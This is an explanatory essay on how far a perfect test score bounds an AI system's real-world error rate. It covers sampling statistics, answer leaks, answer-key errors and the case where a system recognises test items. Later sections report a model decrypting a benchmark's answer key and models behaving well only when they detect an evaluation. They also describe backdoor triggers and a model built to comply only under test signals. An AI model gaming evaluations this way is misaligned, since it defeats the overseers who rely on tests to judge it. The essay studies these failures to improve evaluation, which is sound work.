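A batch of 10,300 answers is bad here if at least 101 of them are wrong, and it passes if the system gets all 300 test items right. When the test items are selected at random, the hypergeometric bound guarantees that a bad batch passes at most 5% of the time. People often misread this as a guarantee that a batch that passed is rarely bad.

Imagine that every batch has either 10 wrong answers or 101. A batch with 10 passes 74% of the time and one with 101 passes 5% of the time. If 900 of 1,000 batches are bad, about 45 of those pass, along with about 74 of the 100 good ones. About 38% of the batches that pass are then bad. Other starting points give very different results:

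| Batches that are bad | Batches that pass | Bad batches among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 12% | 38% |
| 99% | 6% | 87% |

Election auditors have separate names for the two quantities. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) uses "risk" for the chance that an audit certifies a wrong outcome and "upset probability" for the chance that the outcome is wrong given the ballots sampled. Only the upset probability depends on a prior. The odds that the outcome is right after the audit are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how much more likely the sample is if the outcome is right than if it is wrong. For the operator's two kinds of batch, a pass multiplies the odds that the batch is good by about 15, which is strong evidence but not enough to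 overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against.

A sufficiently pessimistic prior brings the upset probability and the risk close together. Huang and colleagues consider one that gives a 50% probability to an exact tie and spreads the rest over outcomes in which the reported winner won. An audit that keeps the upset probability below 5% under this prior also keeps the risk below about 5.3%. The terms for the two limits are easy to confuse, because *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) calls its limit on the upset probability a "Bayesian risk limit", while "risk limit" already refers to a limit on the risk.

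Ferradini and colleagues correct the same mistake in quantum key distribution, a method by which two parties generate a secret key and abort if they detect signs of eavesdropping. An eavesdropper could guess every measurement setting by luck and leave no trace, and the parties would then accept a key that the eavesdropper knows completely. It is therefore wrong to say that a key is secure given that the parties accepted it. The security proof limits the probability that the key is insecure *and* the parties accept it.

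The operator needs no prior to claim that a batch has at most a 5% probability of being bad and still passing. In the four rows of the table, this probability is 0.5%, 2.5%, 4.5% and 4.9%.

This becomes more useful with many batches, because dividing 5% by the share of batches that pass gives an upper limit on the share of passing batches that are bad. If 80% of batches pass in the long run, at most 6.25% of those are bad. If only 12% pass, the limit is about 42%, so a pass gives little assurance that a batch is good. An operator with a single batch has no pass rate to divide by and needs a prior.

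A result from industrial quality control shows that passing the test can indicate little about how many real answers in a batch are wrong. Suppose each answer, on a test item or a real task, independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. These errors are exchangeable, and only about one batch in 430 passes. But batches that pass and batches that fail have the same average number of wrong real answers, about 200.

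Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, derives the general rule, which goes back to a 1943 paper by Mood. If a stable process makes defective items independently at a fixed rate, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Barnett was replying to two authors who had concluded that sampling reveals nothing about a lot. He objected that sampling does reveal something, because the lot includes the sample. This is a fair reply for a factory that ships the sampled items with the others, but it doesn't help the operator, who cares only about the answers to the real tasks.

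The operator learns from test items because the error rate is unknown. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the expected number of wrong answers on 10,000 real tasks is 105 before the test. After 300 right answers on test items, the 2% rate is very improbable, and the expected number falls to about 11. If the operator already knew that the rate was 2%, the 300 right answers would be luck and would not change the expected number.

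### When errors are only nearly exchangeable

An operator who can't select test items at random may still hope that they are similar enough to the real tasks for the bound to carry over. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a departure from exchangeability can weaken the guarantee in a related problem. Conformal prediction uses the sizes of a model's errors on earlier cases to put a range around its prediction for a new one. If the earlier cases and the new one are exchangeable, the range contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On Australian electricity data whose pattern drifted over time, the standard method's ranges contained the true value less often than the target for a substantial stretch.

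They measure the departure by how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when the new case is swapped with one of the earlier cases. They measure this change with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these distances over the n earlier cases, divided by n + 1.

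The theorem carries over to right and wrong answers. Let d_i be the distance that results from swapping test item i with one particular real task. Then

P(all n test answers right and the real answer wrong) ≤ 1/(n + 1) + (d_1 + … + d_n)/(n + 1)

If errors are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the bound is just its first term, 1/(n + 1), because a lone error among n + 1 answers is equally likely to be any of them. For 300 test items, that is 0.33%. If every d_i is 0.02, the bound rises to about 2.3%. Like the security guarantee for quantum keys, it limits the probability of a pass and an error together, not the probability of an error given a pass.

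Differences between test items and real tasks matter only if they affect the system's errors. The items can differ in length or wording without weakening the bound, provided the errors follow the same pattern on both. Swapping two cases is also a much milder change than reshuffling all of them. In a slowly drifting series, a swap may barely change the distribution, even though a full reshuffle would destroy the trend.

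For drift, Barber and colleagues recommend giving recent cases more weight. Suppose the distance grows by 0.0002 with each step back through the 300 test items. With equal weights, the limit is 3.3%. If each item has 99% of the weight of the next more recent one, the limit falls to 2.7%. The improvement is small because giving older items less weight also raises the first term, from 0.33% to 1.05%. The weights must be fixed before the results are seen.

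*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. This helps when errors are measured on a continuous scale, but not when answers are simply right or wrong, because the two distances between a test outcome and a real outcome are then equal.

Both equal the difference between e_R and e_T, which is the main difficulty in using such results here. If items are independent, e_T is zero and e_R is 5%, the bound of Barber and colleagues is about 10%. This bound is correct, but it is twice the true figure, and an operator can calculate it only by already knowing e_R. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is meaningless if the distances are large, and that users need some prior knowledge of how their data depart from exchangeability.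 For the operator, this means knowing how problems with known answers differ from problems without them.

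## How do known-answer items differ from real tasks even when the system treats them alike?

A system that makes no attempt to spot tests can still err far less often on test items than on real tasks.

### An easier mix of problems

Problems with known answers tend to be not only easier than unsolved ones but also older and better defined. Suppose the system errs on 1% of easy items and 10% of hard ones, whether or not they are tests. If 80% of the test items are easy, then

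e_T = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If only 40% of the real tasks are easy, then

e_R = 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

An operator who applied the test error rate to 10,000 real tasks would expect 280 wrong answers and get about 640.

An operator who can sort the real tasks into easy and hard without knowing their answers can correct for this. They calculate the test error rate for each group, or stratum, and weight it by that stratum's share of the real tasks. Suppose the system makes two errors on 240 easy test items and six on 60 hard ones, while 40% of the real tasks are easy and 60% are hard. The raw error rate is 2.7%, but the reweighted rate is 0.4 × 0.83% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.3%.

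The correction makes the test items less informative, because the result now depends mostly on the 60 hard ones. If the system has error rates e_1 on easy items and e_2 on hard ones, it gets all 300 right with probability

(1 − e_1)^240 × (1 − e_2)^60

The 95% upper bound on e_R is the largest value of 0.4e_1 + 0.6e_2 that keeps this probability at 5% or more. The worst case puts all the errors in the hard stratum, where e_2 could be as high as 4.9%. The bound on e_R is then 2.9%, about what the operator would get from 100 randomly selected real tasks. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 179 hard items without an error. At the same 80/20 mix, the whole test would need 895 items, and nearly 600 of the easy ones would not help lower the bound.

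The test cannot bound the error rate in a stratum that has no test items. If 1,000 of the 10,000 real tasks are of a kind that nobody has ever solved, the system could get all of them wrong without lowering its test score. The upper bound on e_R then cannot fall below 10%, even if the system gets everything else right. The operator could assume that the unsolved problems resemble the hard stratum, but the test provides no evidence for this. Reweighting also corrects only for differences that the operator can label, so the problems with known answers may still be easier than the others in the hard stratum.

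Test items can also lack the distracting features found in real tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines methods for getting truthful answers from language models on tasks that people cannot check. Some of these methods train on easy problems with known answers, in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones, and others use no known answers at all. Researchers usually evaluate them on data in which nothing stands out more than whether a statement is true. Canavan and colleagues took school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. When they instead added stray punctuation to one of the solutions, accuracy changed by less than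 five points for most methods.

The experiments also mixed the maths with political value judgements, which have no right answer, and the methods were about as confident on those as on the maths. An operator's test items cannot reveal this problem because they all have right answers. The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and somewhat artificial data, so they don't indicate how large the gap would be for a current system, but they show that a method can do well on a tidy test and fail on messier data of the same kind.

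### Leaked answers

The answer to a test item is written down somewhere, so a system that has memorised the answer or can look it up may get the item right without being able to solve it. The system has no such shortcut on the real tasks.

In early 2026 Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One configuration used several copies of the model working together. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an improved check later flagged 11 of that configuration's answers as "unintended solutions", which the model had obtained from leaked benchmark material. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model got eight right, and the configuration's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

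The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model identified the benchmark it was taking in two of the 11 cases. After hundreds of failed searches, the model suspected from the oddly specific wording that the question came from a test. It went through known benchmarks until it reached BrowseComp, found the decryption method and password in public code, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other tasks but failed for technical reasons. In four cases the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable response, so the same behaviour can also make a score too low.

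A change as small as a quarter of a point would matter more in a test meant to show that errors are rare. In the two decryption cases, the model turned to the answer key after ordinary searching had failed, so the leak helped on questions it might otherwise have got wrong. If a system would have made three errors on 300 test items but finds the answers to those three, the upper bound on e_T drops from 2.56% to 0.99%. Leaks unrelated to difficulty distort the bound less. If a random fifth of the 300 items have leaked, the operator effectively has 240 items, and a run with no errors gives an upper bound of 1.24%.

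Newly written items that never leave the operator's computers avoid most of this problem. For older items, mistakes in the answer key can help expose a leak, because a model that keeps giving the key's wrong answers may well have learned the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for such agreement as a sign that a model has seen a benchmark or is overfitted to it.

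### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose 1% of the answers in the key are wrong. A perfect system would disagree with the key on those items, so its chance of scoring 300 out of 300 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A system that errs 1% of the time would have the same chance if the key were perfect.

The operator can rescue the perfect system by looking again at every answer marked wrong. This doesn't help with items on which the system and the key make the same mistake, because the operator marks those right and never looks at them. Such items can make up at most 1% of the total, so

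true e_T ≤ bound from the scores + 1%

This limit is about 2% after 300 items without an error, and it would still be slightly above 1% after a million.

A very long run with no disagreements against such a key should worry the operator. An accurate system should disagree with the key about 30 times in 3,000 items. If it never does, it may have had access to the key, or it may make the same errors as the key, which could easily happen if a similar model wrote the reference answers.

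Many real answer keys are wrong more than 1% of the time. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, although some revisions affected only the explanation of an answer. One question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The original answer was that, if the two models were identical, the draft would be accepted less than 100% of the time because of tiny numerical differences between hardware routines. The reviewers corrected this to exactly 100%.

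The revisions raised GPT-5.2's measured accuracy from 33% to 43%. On items whose question or answer had changed, it rose from 14% to 52%. The reviewers consulted leading models' answers while making corrections, which may have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give, but human experts made the final decisions.

Cleaning up an answer key can make the test less representative. Zhai and colleagues revised items only in fields where experts can reliably settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry, and classed doubtful items from other fields as uncertain. Dropping the uncertain items improves the key but leaves fewer questions that experts find hard to settle. If the real tasks include many such questions, dropping them from the test increases the mismatch in difficulty.

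Errors in an answer key can also hide real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks. Many researchers had considered these benchmarks solved and had stopped examining the last few percent of errors, which they attributed to the key. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or reference answers did account for more than half of the models' apparent errors. The rest were real, and some followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

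Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the questions that at least one of several models got wrong, so they would have missed any mistake in the key that all the models shared. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a statistical indicator to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, but so were 3% of the rest. A key with 3% of its items still in doubt cannot support a 1% bound on e_T. According to the paper, benchmark makers also often build on earlier benchmarks and copy their errors, so two keys may agree only because they have a common source.

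### Near-copies among the test items

Operators often produce test items in families, because writing 30 templates and filling in each one ten ways takes less work than writing 300 separate problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that reading tests include several questions about one passage and that multilingual tests repeat one question in many languages. A system that misunderstands a template will probably get several of its variants wrong, so the variants provide less information than the same number of unrelated items.

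Suppose n items come in clusters of m, and each item has error variance v. Let rho be the correlation between errors on two items in the same cluster, and assume that different clusters are independent. The number of errors in one cluster has variance

m × v + m(m − 1) × rho × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × rho)

There are n/m clusters. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed error rate:

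v × (1 + (m − 1) × rho) / n

For independent items this would be v/n. The clustered items are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × rho)

independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the factor 1 + (m − 1) × rho, called the design effect, to a 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If the clusters differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

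The table shows what this does to a clean run on 300 items.

| Items per cluster | Correlation (rho) | Effective number of items | Upper bound on e_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 300 | 0.99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.258 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The 0.258 comes from *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people. The study collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and these 2,400 answers provided as much information as about 407 independent ones.

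The middle rows of the table are approximate. The formula describes the variance of an error rate, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls using the effective number in a binomial calculation a first-order heuristic. A clean run also gives no information about rho, because the clusters don't differ from one another. An operator without another estimate of rho can count each cluster as a single item, as in the last row. This bound holds for any correlation, because the chance that a cluster contains an error is at least as high as the average error rate of its items.

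Asking the same question repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times. For the model with the most strongly correlated judgements, ten judgements were worth 1.116 independent ones, and the paper estimates that twenty would be worth 1.123. An operator with a budget for 3,000 answers should therefore spend it on new items rather than ten attempts at each of 300.

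None of this affects an operator who picks the test items at random from the batch itself, because the hypergeometric bound holds even when errors are correlated.

### How often a rare target appears

When people are looking for something rare, test items that contain it make it more common, and people search differently when they find things more often. Suppose 30 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer. If a hospital mixes in 300 test mammograms that all show cancer, the share with cancer rises from 0.3% to 3.2%.

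In the first experiment on this effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before reporting one but do not become reliably worse at telling targets from other things. The effect was larger when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, which rarely happens in real screening. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average may be too high.

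Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, show that a test can badly underestimate the miss rate when cancer is more common in the test than in real work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. A hospital that ran only the session would have estimated a miss rate less than half the one in its daily work.

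Cancer was more common in one setting than the other, and the radiologists in the session also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of cancer frequency from the effect of knowing about the study, and it included only 50 cancers.

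Extra targets can also improve the real work. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that this also caused more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered the extra targets through the task, as an operator would scatter test items. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and 80% of the extra targets were the same letter. On the real trials, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared among the extra targets.

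This means e_T can be too low for two reasons. Searchers may be more alert to the kinds of target the operator plants than to the other kinds they are supposed to find. The score also measures their work while test items are present, so their miss rate may rise if the operator removes them.

All these searchers were people. An AI system that handles each item in a separate session cannot detect how common a target is in the batch, but one that works through a long list in a single session might. Rarity in the training data can also matter. Canavan and colleagues gave their methods sets of computer commands to learn from, and 99% or 100% of the examples in each set were safe. The methods that relied on these examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

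## What happens to the bound when the system can recognise test items?

If the system can always tell test items from real tasks, a perfect test score puts no limit on e_R, the real error rate. If it can tell them apart only some of the time, the score still sets a limit, but that limit may be many times higher than the 0.99% limit that 300 error-free items put on e_T.

A system can *recognise* a test if it has any information, such as an item's length or formatting, that makes the item more or less likely to be a test. It *conditions* on the test if it answers differently when an item looks like a test. Recognition does no harm without conditioning, but an operator who can't check the real answers can't easily rule conditioning out. A cautious operator therefore works out how high e_R could be if the system used its information in the most damaging way.

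### Perfect recognition

The probability of any given test score depends on the error rate on test items, e_T, and not on the error rate on real tasks, e_R. Inferring e_R from the score therefore requires an assumption that links the two rates, such as exchangeability. A system that recognises every test item can have an e_T of 0 and any e_R from 0 to 1. With an e_T of 0, it gets every test item right whatever its e_R, so a longer test adds no information about e_R.

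*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the operator's. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would rather write code with security holes. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code on 1% of all tasks, including tests, 1,000 clean tests would cut the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it recognised every test and wrote secure code each time, the tests would come back clean whether or not the assistant was misaligned, and the chance would stay at 50%.

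A system can behave differently on test items without any intent to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except in those episodes.

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if different values give the data the same distribution. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a result of this kind for AI evaluations. If two systems behave identically throughout a finite evaluation and differently elsewhere, no analysis of their behaviour in the evaluation can tell them apart. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that such a pair exists, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a general impossibility. To show that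 the assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how nearly identical the two systems must be. Let d be the average total variation distance between the two systems' outputs on test inputs. Any procedure that examines n outputs will accuse the right system more often than the wrong one by at most n × d. If d is 0.00001, the difference with 300 outputs is at most 0.3 percentage points. If d is zero, there is no difference, however many outputs the procedure examines.

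*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a different kind of score, the average over tasks presented half in contexts that look like tests and half in contexts that look like ordinary use. Evaluators can't tell from this average alone how much a system's behaviour depends on context. For example, a system that scores 1 in the test-like contexts and 0 in the others has the same average as a system that scores 1/2 in both.

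Reporting scores on test items and real tasks separately would expose any difference between them, but the operator can score only the test items. A system that scores 1 on tests and 0 on real tasks therefore looks the same to the operator as one that scores 1 on everything.

Evidence from outside the test can still overturn a claim based on the score. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of evaluation runs, and the developer claims it will scheme at most 10% of the time in use. If other experiments suggest that recognising the evaluation suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use would be about 25% and the claim would be false.

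### When a perfect score is a bad sign

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system recognises tests and gets all of them right. Otherwise it is an honest system that errs on 1% of all items. The honest system has only a 4.9% chance of getting 300 out of 300. After such a score, the probability that the system conditions on tests is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.049) = 17%

It keeps rising if the run continues without an error.

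| Error-free test items | Probability that the system conditions on tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 600 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

If a system that behaves differently on test items would err on 20% of real tasks, a perfect score on 300 test items raises the expected number of errors in 10,000 real tasks from 119 to 425.

A perfect score makes conditioning much more likely only if the operator has good reason to expect an honest system to make mistakes. If the honest error rate were 0.1%, 300 right answers would raise the probability of conditioning only from 1% to 1.3%. A single error would rule out the kind of system described here, which never errs on tests. But a system could also make a few mistakes on tests to look honest. If it erred on 1% of them, as the honest system is assumed to, no score could distinguish the two, and the probability of conditioning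 would stay at 1%.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in other fields. In one example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in 100 is contaminated so that the test gives "Britain" 90% of the time, whatever the pot's origin. If repeated tests all give "Britain", confidence in a British origin peaks after five results and then falls towards 50%, because contamination becomes the better explanation.

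They find that if 1% of police line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. They connect this with an ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if the judges condemned him unanimously. In both of their examples, the hidden fault makes the evidence worthless, so confidence returns to its starting level. The operator, however, can end up less confident than before the test, because a system that hides its errors from tests probably makes more of them.

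### How far apart the two error rates can be

Most systems that recognise tests will do so imperfectly. Let x stand for everything about an item that could affect whether the system gets it right, including the question, its correct answer, its wording and its place in the batch. Let P_T(x) and P_R(x) be the probabilities of x among test items and among real tasks, and let h(x) be the system's chance of error on x. Then e_T is the average of h under P_T, e_R is its average under P_R, and

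e_R − e_T = sum over x of (P_R(x) − P_T(x)) × h(x)

The difference is largest when the system always errs on inputs that are more common among real tasks and never errs on the rest. The sum is then the total variation distance between the two kinds of item, TV, so

e_R ≤ e_T + TV

TV also measures how well a detector could distinguish test items from real tasks. It equals the best detector's true-positive rate (the share of test items it labels "test") minus its false-positive rate (the share of real tasks it labels "test"). The best detector labels an item "test" exactly when the item is more common among test items than among real tasks. If it labels 90% of test items and 10% of real tasks "test", TV is 80 percentage points. After 300 error-free test items, this bound then allows an e_R of up to 81%.

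The operator can look for such differences without knowing any answers to the real tasks, for example by training a classifier to tell test items from real tasks by their inputs. If the classifier labels test items as tests 30 percentage points more often than it does real tasks, TV is at least 30 points. TV may be much larger, because the system may detect differences that the classifier missed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates TV by sorting both kinds of task into a fixed set of categories and comparing the frequencies. This estimate can also be too low, because it misses differences within a category.

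On the other hand, TV includes differences that don't affect errors, such as a harmless label in the margin. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the additive bound to language models that can decline to answer. It also has a version of the bound that counts only differences in how often wrong answers fall below a given score. This version is tighter, but an operator without the real answers can't calculate it.

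Santos-Grueiro derives a related limit from the *mutual information* between what the system sees and whether the item is a test, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If tests and real tasks are equally likely, mutual information ranges from 0 (no information) to 0.693 (perfect recognition) in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The total variation distance between the system's behaviour on tests and on real tasks is then at most the square root of twice the mutual information.

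| What the system can see | Information in nats | Limit from the information | Actual TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue that is right for 60% of each kind of item | 0.020 | 20 points | 20 points |
| A cue that is right for 90% of each kind | 0.368 | 86 points | 80 points |
| A feature of 5% of real tasks that no test has | 0.018 | 19 points | 5 points |
| Which items are tests | 0.693 | 118 points | 100 points |

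The limit is most useful when there are many weak, widespread cues, and it is poor for rare, clear ones. At perfect recognition it exceeds 100 points, which makes it uninformative. If cues are independent within each kind of item, their combined information is at most the sum of the information in each. Ten such cues of 0.002 nats each can therefore make the system's behaviour on test items and real tasks differ by at most 20 points. The derivation assumes that the kind of item affects the system's behaviour only through these cues, so the limit doesn't cover the extra errors that occur because the real tasks are harder.

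### The inflation factor

The additive bound is too weak to support a claim that errors are rare. A total variation distance (TV) of just two percentage points roughly triples the limit, from 0.99% to 2.99%. The bound also allows for a system that errs on every input that is more common among real tasks than among test items, even though such a system would usually make errors on the test items too.

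A ratio bound makes better use of the clean test. Let the *inflation factor*, Lambda, be the largest value of P_R(x) / P_T(x), which is how many times more likely an input can be among real tasks than among tests. Then

e_R = sum over x of (P_R(x) / P_T(x)) × P_T(x) × h(x) ≤ Lambda × e_T

Suppose a system judges 90% of real tasks and 10% of test items to be real. It errs only on items it judges to be real, and at the same rate whether they are real tasks or test items. Lambda is then 90/10, or 9, so the 0.99% bound on e_T gives a bound of 8.9% on e_R. If the system judges only 1% of test items to be real, Lambda is 90 and the bound on e_R is 89%.

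The bound increases this much because the system mistakes only about 30 of the 300 test items for real tasks in the first case and about three in the second. The other items provide no information about how it treats real tasks, because it is careful with anything it takes for a test. Adding test items still lowers the bound, unlike when recognition is perfect. Getting the bound on e_R down to 1% takes 2,695 error-free items if Lambda is 9 and about 27,000 if it is 90.

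If the system never mistakes a real task for a test, Lambda is one divided by the share of tests it fails to recognise. It is 5 for a system that recognises 80% of tests, and 100 for one that recognises 99%.

Lambda also covers differences unrelated to recognition. In the earlier example where hard items made up 20% of the tests and 60% of the real tasks, difficulty alone gives a Lambda of 3. If recognition contributes a further factor of 9, the same for easy and hard items, the two factors multiply to give a Lambda of 27. The bound on e_R after 300 error-free items is then 27%.

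### Real tasks unlike any test

If some inputs occur among the real tasks but never among the tests, Lambda is infinite. The operator can still get a limit by setting these tasks aside and assuming that the system gets all of them wrong. If they make up a share delta of the real tasks, and Lambda is the largest ratio among the other inputs, then

e_R ≤ Lambda × e_T + delta

Suppose 5% of the real tasks mention a customer's account number and none of the tests do, but the items are otherwise alike. After 300 error-free tests, the bound on e_R is 5.9%. As with the unsolved problems in the earlier example, more tests cannot bring the bound below delta, which is 5% here.

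Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, prove a general form of this bound for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Their theorem covers weighted votes among many classifiers and reduces to the formula above for a single one. It also gives an alternative for cases where the largest ratio is enormous but applies only to very rare inputs. The operator squares the ratios, averages them over the test items, takes the square root, and multiplies by the square root of e_T. For the system that judges 90% of real tasks and 10% of test items to be real, this gives 28%, a much looser bound than the 8.9% from the maximum ratio, but it can give a finite answer when the ratios have no maximum.

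The operator can also set aside inputs that are merely rare among the tests, which lowers Lambda and raises delta. Delta only has to cover the amount by which P_R(x) exceeds Lambda × P_T(x), summed over the inputs where P_R(x) is larger. If Lambda is 1, this sum equals TV, so the additive bound is a special case.

Differential privacy uses the same inequality to limit how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person's record was in the data. According to *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), it ensures that someone trying to detect a record has a hit rate of at most a fixed multiple of the false-alarm rate, plus a small constant. The multiple corresponds to Lambda and the constant to delta. Designers of private systems set both numbers by adding random noise of a known size, but an operator who writes test items by hand cannot do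 this and must argue that Lambda is small.

### Features that tests rarely contain

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies how wrong an estimate of e_R must be when a feature that causes errors (a trigger) is rare in testing and common in real use. For example, a self-driving car's test data may contain little snow, while its owner lives where it snows often. The shares of test items and real tasks that contain the trigger are p_T and p_R.

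The main theorem compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically on all items without the trigger. On items with the trigger, their error rates differ by L. The tester is passive, meaning that they draw n items independently from the test pool and see only the outputs. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate e_R, the estimate will be off, on average, for at least one of the two systems by at least

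(p_R × L / 4) × (1 − p_T)^n

With probability (1 − p_T)^n, no test item contains the trigger, so both systems produce the same results and the tester must give the same estimate for both. Their real error rates differ by at least p_R × L, so that estimate must be off by at least p_R × L / 2 for at least one of them. Srivastava's constant is therefore valid but could be twice as large.

Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of tests and 10% of real tasks, the unsafe system always errs on it, and neither system errs otherwise. There is a 74% chance that none of 300 test items contains the trigger. By the theorem, the estimate will be off by at least 1.9 percentage points on average for one of the systems, or 3.7 points with the larger constant. The tester's best strategy is to estimate an error rate of 4.3% after a run with no errors, which is off by an average of 4.3 points for either system.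 The theorem therefore gives the right order of magnitude. With 3,000 test items, the theorem's minimum falls to about 0.1 points, but if no test can contain the trigger, it stays at 2.5 points however many items are used.

Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 items for a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that appears in 0.1% of tests. The same arithmetic gives the number of items needed for a 0.1% bound on e_T.

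The paper's result for adaptive testers, who choose each item based on earlier answers, is much weaker. With a trigger frequency of 0.1% and 300 items, it guarantees an error of only about 0.02 percentage points, because the construction makes the trigger just as rare in real use as in testing. Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap. Every real task carries a code that the model can check but a tester can't forge, so the model could misbehave on every real task without any feasible amount of testing revealing it. A separate theorem covers testers who can inspect the model's internals.

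These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. But people can build simpler versions. Su and colleagues gave a language model a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On ordinary test items, its decisions all matched the untampered model's. On 58 items with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful.

### Why AUROC is a poor guide

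AUROC is a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the detector gives a random test item a higher score than a random real task, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models can tell evaluations from real use, reports it as its main measure. AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but two systems with the same AUROC can have very different limits on e_R.

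A common model assumes that the detector's scores for tests and for real tasks follow normal distributions with the same spread and a higher mean for tests. Under this model, an AUROC of 0.89 means that the two means are 1.73 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would label 81% of tests and 19% of real tasks as tests. A system that errs on exactly the items that score below this threshold has an e_T of 19% and an e_R of 81%, a gap of about 61 points.

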